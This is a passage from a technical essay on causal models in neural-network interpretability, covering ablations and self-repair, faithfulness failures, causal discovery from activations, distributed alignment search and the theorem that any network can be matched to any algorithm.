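A second explanation is that the later components were opposing the ablated one all along. If a component contributes 10 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 3, the cause could be a backup that adds 7 once the contribution is gone. It could also be a counterweight that always subtracts 70 per cent of the contribution, in which case the logit falls from 3 to 0. The direct effect is 10 and the total effect is 3 in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter can halve the contribution to 5. The logit then falls by 1.5 if there is a counterweight,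 and by 5 if there is a backup that switches on only at zero.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) pursues this idea by varying the strength of the intervention, treating zero ablation and mean ablation as different doses. It finds that the opposition is already present in the undisturbed model. On the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object, the seven heads that the study could reach and that followed its dose law were all counterweights. Seven heads on one task cannot rule out true backups elsewhere, but the results of McGrath and colleagues partly support the finding. By layer 23, almost all of the response to an ablation in their results came from MLPs that opposed the answer less than before.

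Self-repair doesn't conflict with the causal model under any of these explanations. The later layers keep the same weights and mechanisms, and they return different values because an ancestor has changed. Solving the altered equations gives the total effect exactly. However, the assumption that each component has a single degree of importance fails. If two components can each fully replace the other, removing either one has no total effect, but removing both would destroy the answer. McGrath and colleagues, who originally wanted to automate ablation studies, warn that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact network works.

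### Which actions count as interventions

An intervention is a change to a model's equations, whereas an action is something a person does. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that a causal model makes testable predictions about actions only once someone has specified which actions count as which interventions.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When an action finally leaves A unchanged, she takes this as confirmation. By her rule, an action counts as the intervention only if the result matches the prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues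 prove that under this rule, no experiment can refute a model that fits the pre-intervention data.

The rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that all seem reasonable:

- An action that produces the result predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
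- An action that creates dependencies which the graph excludes does not count as an intervention.

For any action that changes the distribution of the variables, only Sofia's circular rule meets all four conditions. A modeller who wants testable predictions has to give up at least one. For instance, they could count every action that gives B the right value as an intervention on B, even if it also changes A. Omar's first attempt would then have refuted Sofia's model, but any clumsy experiment would also refute a correct model.

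Jørgensen and colleagues regard neural networks as an exception. A network is built to be a causal model, so setting a neuron to a value has an unambiguous meaning. Overwriting Y1 with 0 is the intervention Y1 = 0, whatever the output is.

The ambiguity returns when a variable summarises several neurons. In one of their examples, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the average heart disease score is 2·LDL − HDL. A model fitted to data collected without intervention predicts that raising total cholesterol by 1 raises the score by ½, but raising it through LDL adds 2 and raising it through HDL subtracts 1. The difference D = Y1 − Y2 in the max network is ambiguous in the same way. On the input (5, 3), an experimenter can set D to 4 with Y1 = 4 and Y2 = 0, which gives an output of 6, or with Y1 = 6 and Y2 = 2, which gives 8. A prediction about setting D has no definite meaning until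 someone chooses how to set Y1 and Y2.

Excluding unreachable states would settle this case, since only the first choice is reachable. But a researcher who decides which states to exclude after seeing the outputs is in Sofia's position, because they can blame any failed prediction on an improper intervention. The check in *reward-lens* makes this mistake easy because it uses the size of a patch's effect to decide whether the patch is pernicious. A rule based only on the internal values, chosen before the experiment, would leave the explanation open to refutation.

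## What the statistical assumptions become inside a network

An experimenter can see a unit's effects directly by overwriting its value, but someone who only records a network's values has to infer the causal arrows from statistical patterns, as Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines did with the marsh grass. Their methods assume the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, which suit systems where chance affects every variable, whereas in a trained network chance usually affects only the inputs.

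### From a graph to independence

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are independent given a third variable if they are independent among cases where the third has the same value. The causal Markov condition is that every variable is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. Suppose the grill's gas level varies from evening to evening, wind disturbs the flame, and some cuts of meat are thicker than others. Then, among evenings with the same flame, the gas level gives no further information about how well done the meat is.

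Other independences follow from these, and Pearl's criterion of d-separation finds them all from the graph. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, a paper that first appeared in 1989, define it by looking at every path between two variables, whatever the direction of its arrows. (This is Dan Geiger, not the Geiger of *Causal Abstraction*.) A set C of known variables blocks a path if either of these conditions holds:

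- The path runs through a member of C, and at least one of the path's arrows points out of that member, as in A → C → B or A ← C → B.
- Two arrows on the path meet head to head, as in A → M ← B, and neither M nor any descendant of M is in C.

C d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. In the max network, every path between X1 and X2 has a head-to-head meeting, so the graph implies that the inputs are independent when nothing else is known. Learning that Y3 is 8 makes them dependent, because X2 must then be 8 − X1. Learning only Z, a descendant of Y3, also makes them dependent, because if Z is 5 and X1 is 3, X2 must be 5.

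Geiger, Verma and Pearl state the theorem that two variables are independent given C in every probability distribution that fits the graph if C d-separates them. Otherwise, the variables are dependent given C in at least one such distribution.

Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, means that the distribution has no independences except those implied by d-separation. In a structural causal model with independent disturbances, the Markov condition holds by construction, but *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) points out that faithfulness is an extra assumption and may be false. In the grill example, if gas level and meat were independent, faithfulness would let us conclude that no chain of arrows leads from one to the other.

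The classic exception is a pair of effects that cancel. Suppose Y = 2X and Z = 3Y − 6X, each with independent noise added. Raising X by 1 raises Z by 6 through Y and lowers it by 6 directly, so X and Z are independent even though an arrow joins them. The PC algorithm would delete that arrow and then wrongly draw one from Z to Y. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) describes the general case, ab + c = 0, and calls it very rare.

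### When only the inputs are random

We give a network a probability distribution by drawing its inputs at random and computing everything else from them. If the inputs are independent of one another, the Markov condition holds in a stronger form than usual. Given X1 and X2, the unit Y1 is constant, so it is independent of everything, even its own descendant Z. Geiger and Pearl (1990), in *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks*, call this a global independence because it is not limited to the variables that come earlier in the graph.

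Once all the inputs are known, every unit is a constant, so any two units are independent given the inputs. But no set of other variables can d-separate the hidden unit Y1 from the output Z, because an arrow joins them directly. Faithfulness therefore fails in any feed-forward network with a hidden unit connected to the output, whatever its weights.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl developed an extended criterion for deterministic variables, called D-separation with a capital D. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, shows that it amounts to enlarging the set of known variables and then applying ordinary d-separation. (He credits the AI tool Claude Code with noticing this equivalence.) Start with the known set C and add every non-input variable whose parents are all in the set. Repeat until there is nothing left to add:

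C₀ = C, and Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ {non-input variables whose parents are all in Cₙ}

For the max network with C = {X1, X2}, the first round adds Y1, Y2 and Y3, and the second adds Z. D-separation then correctly implies that Y1 and Z are independent given the inputs.

D-separation still misses independences that depend on the particular weights. Suppose we know the three hidden units instead of the inputs. We can then recover both inputs, since X1 = ½(Y3 + Y1 − Y2) and X2 = ½(Y3 − Y1 + Y2). Given the hidden layer, both inputs are constant and therefore independent. But the rule for enlarging C only works forwards along the arrows, so it never adds X1 or X2, and D-separation leaves them connected through Y3.

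*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that when some variables are functions of others, generally no graph satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness. In its example, X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus independent noise. X provides no further information about Z once Y is known, and Y provides none once X is known. A faithful graph would have to represent both of these independences as separations, which in any graph would imply that Z is separated from X and Y together. The Markov condition would then make Z independent of X and Y, but Z depends on them.

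The rule behind this implication is called intersection. According to Geiger and Pearl, it holds for every distribution in which all combinations of values have positive probability. Deterministic mechanisms violate this condition because they make most combinations impossible.

Under Mooij's definition, D-separation covers this example, because knowing the list adds the mean to the set of known variables. Garrabrant and colleagues say that even D-separation does not cover it, but this disagreement does not affect their main point. That point matters for interpretability because researchers might use a summary such as a mean as a variable in a smaller model. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that this limitation of graphs is why detailed variables and their summaries must be kept in separate causal models.

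### Cancelling paths in the max network

Determinism is not the only reason why faithfulness can fail in a network. Let X1 take the values 4, 5 and 6 with equal probability, and let X2 independently take the values 1, 2 and 3. X1 is then always larger, so Y1 = X1 − X2, Y2 = 0 and Y3 = X1 + X2. The output is

Z = ½(X1 − X2) + ½(X1 + X2) = X1

X2 is therefore independent of Z, although the paths X2 → Y1 → Z and X2 → Y3 → Z both join them. Raising X2 by 1 lowers the output by ½ along one path and raises it by ½ along the other:

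| X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

Such a cancellation would be a strange coincidence in an estuary, but it can be part of the solution in a network. When X1 is always larger, the right answer does not depend on X2. If the hidden units mix the two inputs, the network has to remove the influence of X2 before the output to be accurate. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the weights towards cancellation.

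A trained network would probably cancel X2 only approximately, but the remaining correlation would still be hard to detect. If the weight from Y3 to Z were 0.51 instead of 0.5, the output would be 1.01·X1 + 0.01·X2. Its correlation with X2 would be about 0.01, and a researcher who didn't take X1 into account would need tens of thousands of inputs to detect it reliably.

D-separation does not detect the cancellation, because nothing in the known set determines Y1 or Y3. Factored space models, an alternative proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, do detect it. They treat every variable as a function of independent background factors, which here are the two inputs. The history of a variable is, roughly, the smallest set of factors needed to compute it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. On these inputs, the history of Z is X1 alone, so Z is structurally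 independent of X2. However, this method requires examining the functions themselves, which a graph was supposed to make unnecessary.

Effects can also cancel across inputs. If a and b are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, the distance network returns 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Raising a from 0 to 1 raises the output if b is 0 and lowers it if b is 1. The output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a is, so a and the output are independent. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists this "exclusive or" pattern as a cause of unfaithfulness, along with cancelling paths and determinism. This independence disappears if b is biased. For example, if b is 1 with probability 0.6, the output is 1 with probability 0.6 when a is 0 and 0.4 when a is 1.

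### Searching for arrows in recorded activations

These failures make it unreliable to run a causal discovery algorithm on a network's recorded values. We can work through the PC algorithm by hand on the nine input pairs above, assuming that it tests independence perfectly. Y2 is always 0, so we leave it out. The other five variables have six arrows between them. Starting from a link between every pair, PC gives this result:

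| Links | In the network? | After the search? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1–Y1, X1–Y3 | yes | no | when Z is known, X1 is a constant |
| Y1–Z, Y3–Z | yes | no | when X1 is known, Z is a constant |
| X2–Y1, X2–Y3 | yes | yes | no independence that PC tests removes them |
| X1–Z | no | yes | Z always equals X1 |
| Y1–Y3 | no | yes | PC never considers X1 and X2 together, having deleted the links to X1 |

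The search loses four of the six arrows and adds two false links. In the resulting graph, X1 causes the output directly, and the hidden units have no effect on it. More data would not help, because we already assumed that every test was perfect.

Determinism alone can cause such errors. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X. Z is independent of Y given X, and independent of X given Y, so PC deletes both possible links to Z and leaves Z with no cause.

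*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several algorithms modified for data with deterministic relations. One approach, which Scheines and others considered in 1996, removes the deterministic variables before the search. In a neural network, this would leave only the inputs. Lemeire and others instead look for variables that are "information equivalent", meaning that either one gives the same information about a third. In the max network on these inputs, X1 and Z are information equivalent for every other variable. An algorithm that recognises this equivalence can avoid deleting links because of it, but the recorded values do not show which of the two variables the hidden units depend on.

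Another option is to combine variables into vectors. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that faithfulness may fail among the components of a vector and still hold between vectors. Combining them does not solve the problem for the max network. If H is the whole hidden layer, the graph contains the path X2 → H → Z, but X2 is still independent of Z, and the inputs still determine H.

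### Inputs as confounders

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. When a researcher observes a network's hidden units without setting their values, the inputs confound the relationship between those units and the output. Suppose that X2 is always 2 while X1 takes the values 4, 5 and 6. Y1 is then 2, 3 and 4, and the output is 4, 5 and 6, so the output rises by 1 each time Y1 rises by 1. But overwriting Y1 with a value higher by 1 raises the output by only ½. The other ½ in the observed data comes from Y3, which also rises with X1.

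When inputs are correlated, an input can predict the output without affecting it. If the recorded pairs are (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3), for example, X2 predicts the output perfectly, although changing X2 alone within its range doesn't change the output. The Markov condition is also false for the network's graph, because X1 and X2 are dependent and the graph contains no common cause of them. Adding a hidden cause of both would fix this, but the graph would then include something outside the network.

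*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) adds to the model the causal relations between its inputs. In the paper's medical example, a network predicts recovery time from a patient's initial health, treatment and aftercare. If doctors give aggressive treatment to the sickest patients, the network may associate that treatment with slow recovery caused by the illness. Saha and colleagues therefore separate each input into the part that comes from its causes and the part that does not. An input's intrinsic contribution is how much learning the second part changes the uncertainty about the output.

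The method requires an acyclic graph of the inputs without hidden confounders, and its results depend heavily on that graph. Suppose a network's output equals its input X1, and another input, X2, causes X1 so that X1 = X2 + 3 plus a little noise. X2 then gets nearly all the credit for the output because it accounts for nearly all the variation in X1, even though changing X2 while holding X1 fixed does not change the output. If X1 causes X2 instead, X1 gets the credit. These results may be exactly what a doctor needs to know, but they describe the patients and the network together rather than how the network computes its answer.

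### What interventions settle

Overwriting a unit breaks its connection with the inputs, which removes the confounding. Detecting paths that cancel can require holding another unit fixed as well. Changing X2 from 3 to 2 while X1 stays at 5 leaves the max network's output at 5, just as in the recorded data. If the experimenter also holds Y3 at 8, Y1 rises from 2 to 3 and the output rises to 5.5, which shows that X2 affects the output through Y1. A researcher with access to every unit can test each arrow this way, or simply read the weights.

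The difficulty returns when researchers want a simpler explanation, because several may fit the same evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of statistical inference. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately omitted the correction for multiple comparisons.

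The paper repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT whose weights are random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it finds values inside the network that correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative, and a simple probe predicts the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations, but not effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than those in a random network. The paper therefore recommends analysing a randomised copy of the network with the same method, though it calls this a low bar.

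In its framework, an explanation is a simpler model fitted to the network on a chosen distribution of inputs. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure errors. The choice of questions matters. For example, "copy the first input" describes the max network's output correctly only when the first input is at least as large as the second.

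Several explanations can remain possible for two reasons. One is underspecification, where many models fit the same data, as often happens with probes. The paper's remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The other is overdetermination, where several mechanisms in the network are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and the remedy is more targeted interventions. The paper counts the Hydra effect as overdetermination, which is right only if the later layers contain true backups rather than the counterweights discussed earlier.

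Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* that observational data cannot always distinguish between models, however much of it there is. Suppose two models agree on everything that ever occurs but disagree on half of the possible interventions. Any prediction for one of those interventions is wrong for at least one of the models. A learner that only observes therefore has an expected error rate of at least a quarter for at least one of the two models.

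One experiment demonstrates the problem using images of three handwritten digits in which ink colour tracks the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels 26 per cent of the time, as often as colour-based labels did.

The method keeps a list of all the candidate models that fit the observations. It repeatedly chooses an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, performs it on the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. For example, setting X2 to 7 while X1 is 5 distinguishes "return the larger input" from "copy the first input", because they predict 7 and 5. The search stops when no intervention within a chosen limit could distinguish the remaining candidates. If the original list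 included the true model, all remaining candidates then match its predictions for every intervention within that limit. For the digit networks, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

The guarantee depends on that condition. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some of the certificates covering that unit were false, and the procedure did not reveal this. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69 per cent of the false certificates. It is therefore worth using some interventions to check the list of candidates as well as to choose between them.

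A list of candidates also requires someone to think of the right high-level variables. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn these variables from low-level measurements instead. They assume that every arrow between two measured variables passes through one of a small number of hidden factors. Let A be the table of arrows, with a 1 wherever one variable is a parent of another. With m factors, it breaks down into two smaller tables:

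A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ

Q records which variables feed each factor, R records which variables each factor feeds, and ⋄ means that A has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first feeds at least one factor that feeds the second. The paper proves that the factors form a valid higher-level causal model. To recover the factors up to simple changes of description, it also assumes that each factor has "anchors", which are measured variables that only it influences or that influence only it.

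A densely connected network satisfies the first assumption too easily. In the max network, two factors account for all nine arrows, one between the inputs and the hidden units and one between the hidden units and the output. But the first factor must carry enough information to compute all three hidden units, so it could be the pair (X1, X2). The factors then reproduce the layers and don't show how the network finds the larger number. A more informative result requires a sparser graph, and learning one from recorded activations is likely to run into the same ambiguities as the PC algorithm.

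Saulus and colleagues tested their theory on simulated systems whose higher-level model they knew. They also applied the method to a network trained on arithmetic and assessed the learned variables qualitatively. An experimenter can overwrite any unit in such a network, but to intervene on a learned factor they first have to know which combination of units represents it.

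## Changing the variables when single units are the wrong ones

A factor that involves several units is hard to intervene on, because ordinary interventions act on whole units. This problem is common in trained networks, where a feature often involves many units and units are often polysemantic, meaning that each takes part in several features. Before that term was in use, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described concepts in 1986 as patterns across many units. Geiger, Harding and Icard count this kind of overlapping code among the key lessons of neural network research in that decade.

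Geiger and colleagues point out that hard and soft interventions both replace a variable's entire mechanism. Overwriting a polysemantic unit therefore disturbs every feature the unit helps to carry, while other units still carry the rest of the feature the experimenter wanted to change. The remedy is to describe the network with different variables.

### Two bits rotated by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model that computes "and". Its inputs X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1, and its other mechanisms, with rounded numbers, are:

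- Y1 = 0.94·X1 + 0.34·X2
- Y2 = −0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2
- Z = 1 if 1.28·Y1 + 0.60·Y2 equals 2, and 0 otherwise

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the two units encode the two input bits in a coordinate system rotated by that angle.

| X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 | 1.28·Y1 + 0.60·Y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
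| 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher guesses that Y1 holds the first bit and Y2 the second. An interchange intervention with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1) tests the guess. If Y1 held the first bit, copying Y1's value from the source would make both bits 1, and the output would be 1. But the weighted sum becomes 1.28·1.28 + 0.60·0.94 = 2.20, so the output is 0.

The same copy fails even without the strict requirement that the sum equal 2. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a version in which the output is true whenever the two units add up to more than 1.8. After the copy, they add up to only 1.54.

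### Translating a model into new variables

A translation re-describes a model in new variables without losing any information. It starts with a function τ that turns each total setting of the old variables into a total setting of the new ones, and that has an inverse, τ⁻¹. The mechanism of a new variable X* is then

F_X*(v*) = Proj_X*(τ(F_V(τ⁻¹(v*))))

Here v* is a setting of the new variables, and F_V applies all the old mechanisms at once. Read from the inside out, the formula turns v* back into a setting of the old variables, applies the old mechanisms, turns the results into values of the new variables, and picks out the value of X*.

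In the "and" model, we can keep X1, X2 and Z and rotate the two units back by 20 degrees:

- B1 = 0.94·Y1 − 0.34·Y2
- B2 = 0.34·Y1 + 0.94·Y2

Substituting the old mechanisms into the first line gives B1 = (0.94² + 0.34²)·X1, because the terms with X2 cancel. The squares of an angle's cosine and sine add up to 1, so B1 = X1. Likewise, B2 = X2, and the output's mechanism becomes "Z = 1 if B1 + B2 equals 2". Each new variable holds one bit. The translated model has four arrows, two fewer than the original, because each hidden variable now has one parent instead of two.

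The interchange intervention that failed before now succeeds. Copying B1 = 1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives B1 + B2 = 2 and an output of 1. To do this in the network itself, an experimenter lets the network compute Y1 and Y2, rotates them, overwrites B1, and rotates the result back. This changes (Y1, Y2) from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60). The operation is an interventional, the same kind of rule as steering, rather than a hard intervention on either unit, because both units still depend on X2.

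Geiger and colleagues prove that the two descriptions always agree. If i* is a hard intervention on the new variables and I is the matching rule for the old ones, then

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(τ(M)_i*)

An experimenter therefore gets the same result whether they alter the units and then translate the outcome, or translate the model first and then fix the new variable.

### Edits that behave like hard interventions

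Not every rule for editing units amounts to setting a variable. Geiger and colleagues identify two properties that make hard interventions modular:

- When two edits act on different variables, their order does not matter.
- When two edits act on the same variable, the last one wins.

Edits to B1 and B2 have both properties. Setting B1 to 1 and B2 to 0 leaves the units at (0.94, −0.34) in either order, and a later edit to B1 erases the earlier one. Steering lacks the second property because its additions accumulate. A set of edits with the same algebraic structure as hard interventions is called an intervention algebra, and the paper proves that edits with these two properties generate one.

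Several new variables can even come from a single old one. In another of the paper's examples, a variable holds a whole number and each rule fixes one digit. Setting the hundreds digit of 4,725 to 1 gives 4,125, with the other digits unchanged. Edits to different digits give the same result in any order, and a later edit to a digit replaces an earlier one, so each digit behaves as its own variable. This is a simple picture of how one unit could carry several features.

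A translation also settles what it means to set the difference D = Y1 − Y2 in the max network, which was ambiguous before. Two units need two new variables, so D must have a partner, and setting D leaves the partner's value alone. On the input (5, 3), where D is 2, setting D to 4 has these effects:

| Partner of D | Y1 | Y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Y1 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Y1 + Y2 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
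| the smaller of Y1 and Y2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

All four pairs are valid translations, so the effect of D depends on the variable that accompanies it.

With the last partner, the summary of the distance network as "take the difference, then drop the sign" also holds when we set D. Let M be the smaller of H1 and H2, and let D = H1 − H2. Together they determine both units, and the output is |D| + 2M. M is 0 on every input, so setting D to any value makes the network return that value without its sign. The case in which both units were 2 is an intervention on M, which the summary does not cover. This translation is not linear, because with a linear partner the output would be a weighted sum of D and the partner, which cannot drop the sign of D.

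Changing the variables can also spoil ones that were already good. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example with two bits, X1 and X2, each of which stands for one concept. It replaces X1 with a bit that is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and keeps X2. This change is reversible, so it preserves every prediction. But setting X1 to 0 now means copying the current value of X2 into the new bit, rather than setting the new bit to a constant. Recovering X1 also takes both bits, so the two concepts no longer have separate bits.

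Zaghw and colleagues then consider concepts that each occupy a block of several variables. They prove that a change of variables preserves every possible pairing of concepts with blocks only if it transforms each block separately, apart from reordering the variables. Other changes may still preserve a particular pairing. If a researcher finds a concept in a block of eight dimensions, the right target for an intervention is therefore the whole block, because its individual axes could have been chosen differently without affecting the concept.

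### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. Earlier studies had tried out groups of units one after another, and could only find variables that occupied separate groups. The new method works as follows:

1. Choose a smaller causal model, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions that each intermediate variable of the smaller model will occupy.
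2. Start with some rotation R of the layer. Formally, R is an orthogonal matrix, which turns or reflects vectors without changing their lengths.
3. Run the network on a base input and on one source input for each variable. Record the layer's values each time and multiply them by R.
4. In the rotated base vector, replace each variable's dimensions with those from its source, and keep the remaining dimensions.
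5. Multiply by R⁻¹ to return to the original units, and finish the forward pass.
6. Perform the matching interchange intervention on the smaller model, which gives the target answer.
7. Adjust R slightly so that the network gives the target answer a higher probability, and repeat with other inputs.

Write h_b for the layer's values on the base, h_j for its values on source j, and P_j for the operation that keeps only the dimensions of variable j. P_0 keeps the dimensions that belong to no variable. The layer's new values are

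h = R⁻¹(P_0·R·h_b + P_1·R·h_1 + … + P_k·R·h_k)

Training changes only R and keeps the network's weights and the smaller model frozen. It minimises the sum of −log p(y | h) over many choices of base and sources, where y is the target answer and p is the probability that the network gives it. The researcher chooses the layer and the numbers of dimensions by hand.

The original test used a network with three layers that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The smaller model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second pair does. In the first layer, Geiger, Wu and colleagues obtained these interchange intervention accuracies, where guessing would give about 0.5:

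| Variables in the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| rotated, 1 dimension per relation (16 units) | 0.88 |
| rotated, 2 dimensions per relation (16 units) | 0.97 |
| rotated, 8 dimensions per relation (16 units) | 1.00 |
| best groups of neighbouring units found by search | 0.60 |
| groups of units closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |

The method clearly found something that was not visible in single units. A rival model, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, scored no higher than 0.55 in any layer. However, each score is the best of three runs and was measured on the examples used to train the rotation. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well a rotation can fit than of how well it would predict new cases.

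Even a perfect score may not show what a variable represents. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, such as "taxi" and "car". Rotated dimensions in layer 9 fitted a variable for whether the first word implies the second with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation, within those dimensions, separated them into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network had stored the two words in those dimensions, but not necessarily their relation. In the equality network, the same check failed to recover the first object from the variable for its pair (0.51), which is good evidence that this network does compute the relation.

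Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tried the method on networks with random weights, which performed the task no better than chance. No rotation improved the method's accuracy when the hidden layers were small, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input. They took the results as evidence that the method cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The rise is still a warning, because with a large enough hidden layer the search began to find an algorithm in networks that could not do the task.

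### Any network can be matched to any algorithm

The main objection to this approach turns that warning into a theorem. Sutter and colleagues observe that nothing in the definition of a translation requires it to be a rotation. They allow any reversible map from a layer's units to new variables, and consider interchange interventions, including those whose source run already contains an intervention. They make five assumptions:

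- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always give different values in every layer.
- In every layer, there are values that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has a unit for each variable of the algorithm, in a compatible order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

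Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task fits the network perfectly under some map. The second assumption can fail for ReLU layers, which turn many different numbers into zero, but Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights.

The max network shows how the proof works. Let the inputs be positive whole numbers, and consider an absurd algorithm with an intermediate variable V that records whether X1 is odd or even. Nothing in the max network computes this. The algorithm returns the larger input if V is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Without interventions, V is always correct, so the algorithm always gives the right answer. If V comes from the source (5, 3) while the base is (4, 3), V records "odd" although X1 is 4, so the algorithm returns 0.

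To match them anyway, we replace the three hidden units with three new variables, A, B and C. The hidden layer has only as many ordinary states as there are possible inputs, so we can give each state its own code number. We choose the map so that A, B and C each identify the complete state on their own. We can work out both inputs from A, and therefore whether X1 is odd, so A can serve as V.

We now copy A from (5, 3) into the run on (4, 3). A then encodes one state while B and C encode another. No input produces this combination, so we can still map it back to any unused state of the hidden units. The algorithm should return 0, so we choose a state for which the network outputs 0, such as Y1 = 1, Y2 = −1 and Y3 = 0. We do the same for every other combination, using a different state each time. There are always enough unused states because the real numbers are uncountable. The interchange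 intervention accuracy is now 100 per cent, but only because we built the correct output for every possible intervention into the map.

Sutter and colleagues then trained and compared three kinds of such maps: one that leaves the units as they are, a linear one like the original rotation, and a non-linear one built from a reversible neural network. On the equality task, the linear map fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first, as in the original study. The non-linear map fitted nearly perfectly in all three layers. The relations had therefore appeared to be located in the early layers partly because of the kind of map used. Even with random weights, the most complex maps reached more than 80 per cent.

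The other task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which represents whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. Because these models cannot do the task, the theorem does not cover them, and the right answers must have come from training the map.

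The maps sometimes failed. On the equality task, the causal model with a variable for the first object's identity stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy under every kind of map, even though the network's values seem to contain that information. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

Choosing which maps to allow between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables leads to what is called the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes in another way. If they allow every map, a perfect fit is no evidence for any particular algorithm. Researchers never settled a similar dispute about probes, which may learn the answers themselves if they are powerful enough.

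### Control, prediction and the choice of map

One reply is to accept the theorem but dispute its significance. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect it with an old debate in philosophy, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that physical systems implement computations far too easily if implementation is defined loosely enough. Many philosophers answered that a real implementation must also reproduce the computation's causal structure. The theorem appears to refute that answer too, because the matched network responds to interventions exactly as the algorithm does.

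In their own account, whose slogan is "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if some translation of the system has the algorithm as a simplified causal model. They are inclined to think this condition is also sufficient. Their example is a circuit for the equality task. One variable, D1, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. We can keep D1 and replace D2 with a variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. This new variable records whether the second pair matches, and the output becomes a comparison of the two relations. By their definition, the circuit therefore implements an algorithm that compares two relations, even though D1 has no effect on its output.

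Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people will resist this conclusion. They reply that the translation does what a causal explanation should do, because an experimenter can use it to change the system one concept at a time. On this view the theorem is partly good news, since it gives a method for controlling any network that solves a task. This answers the charge that an unrestricted match has no content, but it is a weak defence of the match as an explanation. In the max network, "setting V to odd" produces 0 because the map inserts a state chosen for that output. An experimenter gains control of the output but learns nothing about how the network finds the larger number. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that such edits may be too complex for anyone to find or carry out, which would make the explanation less convincing.

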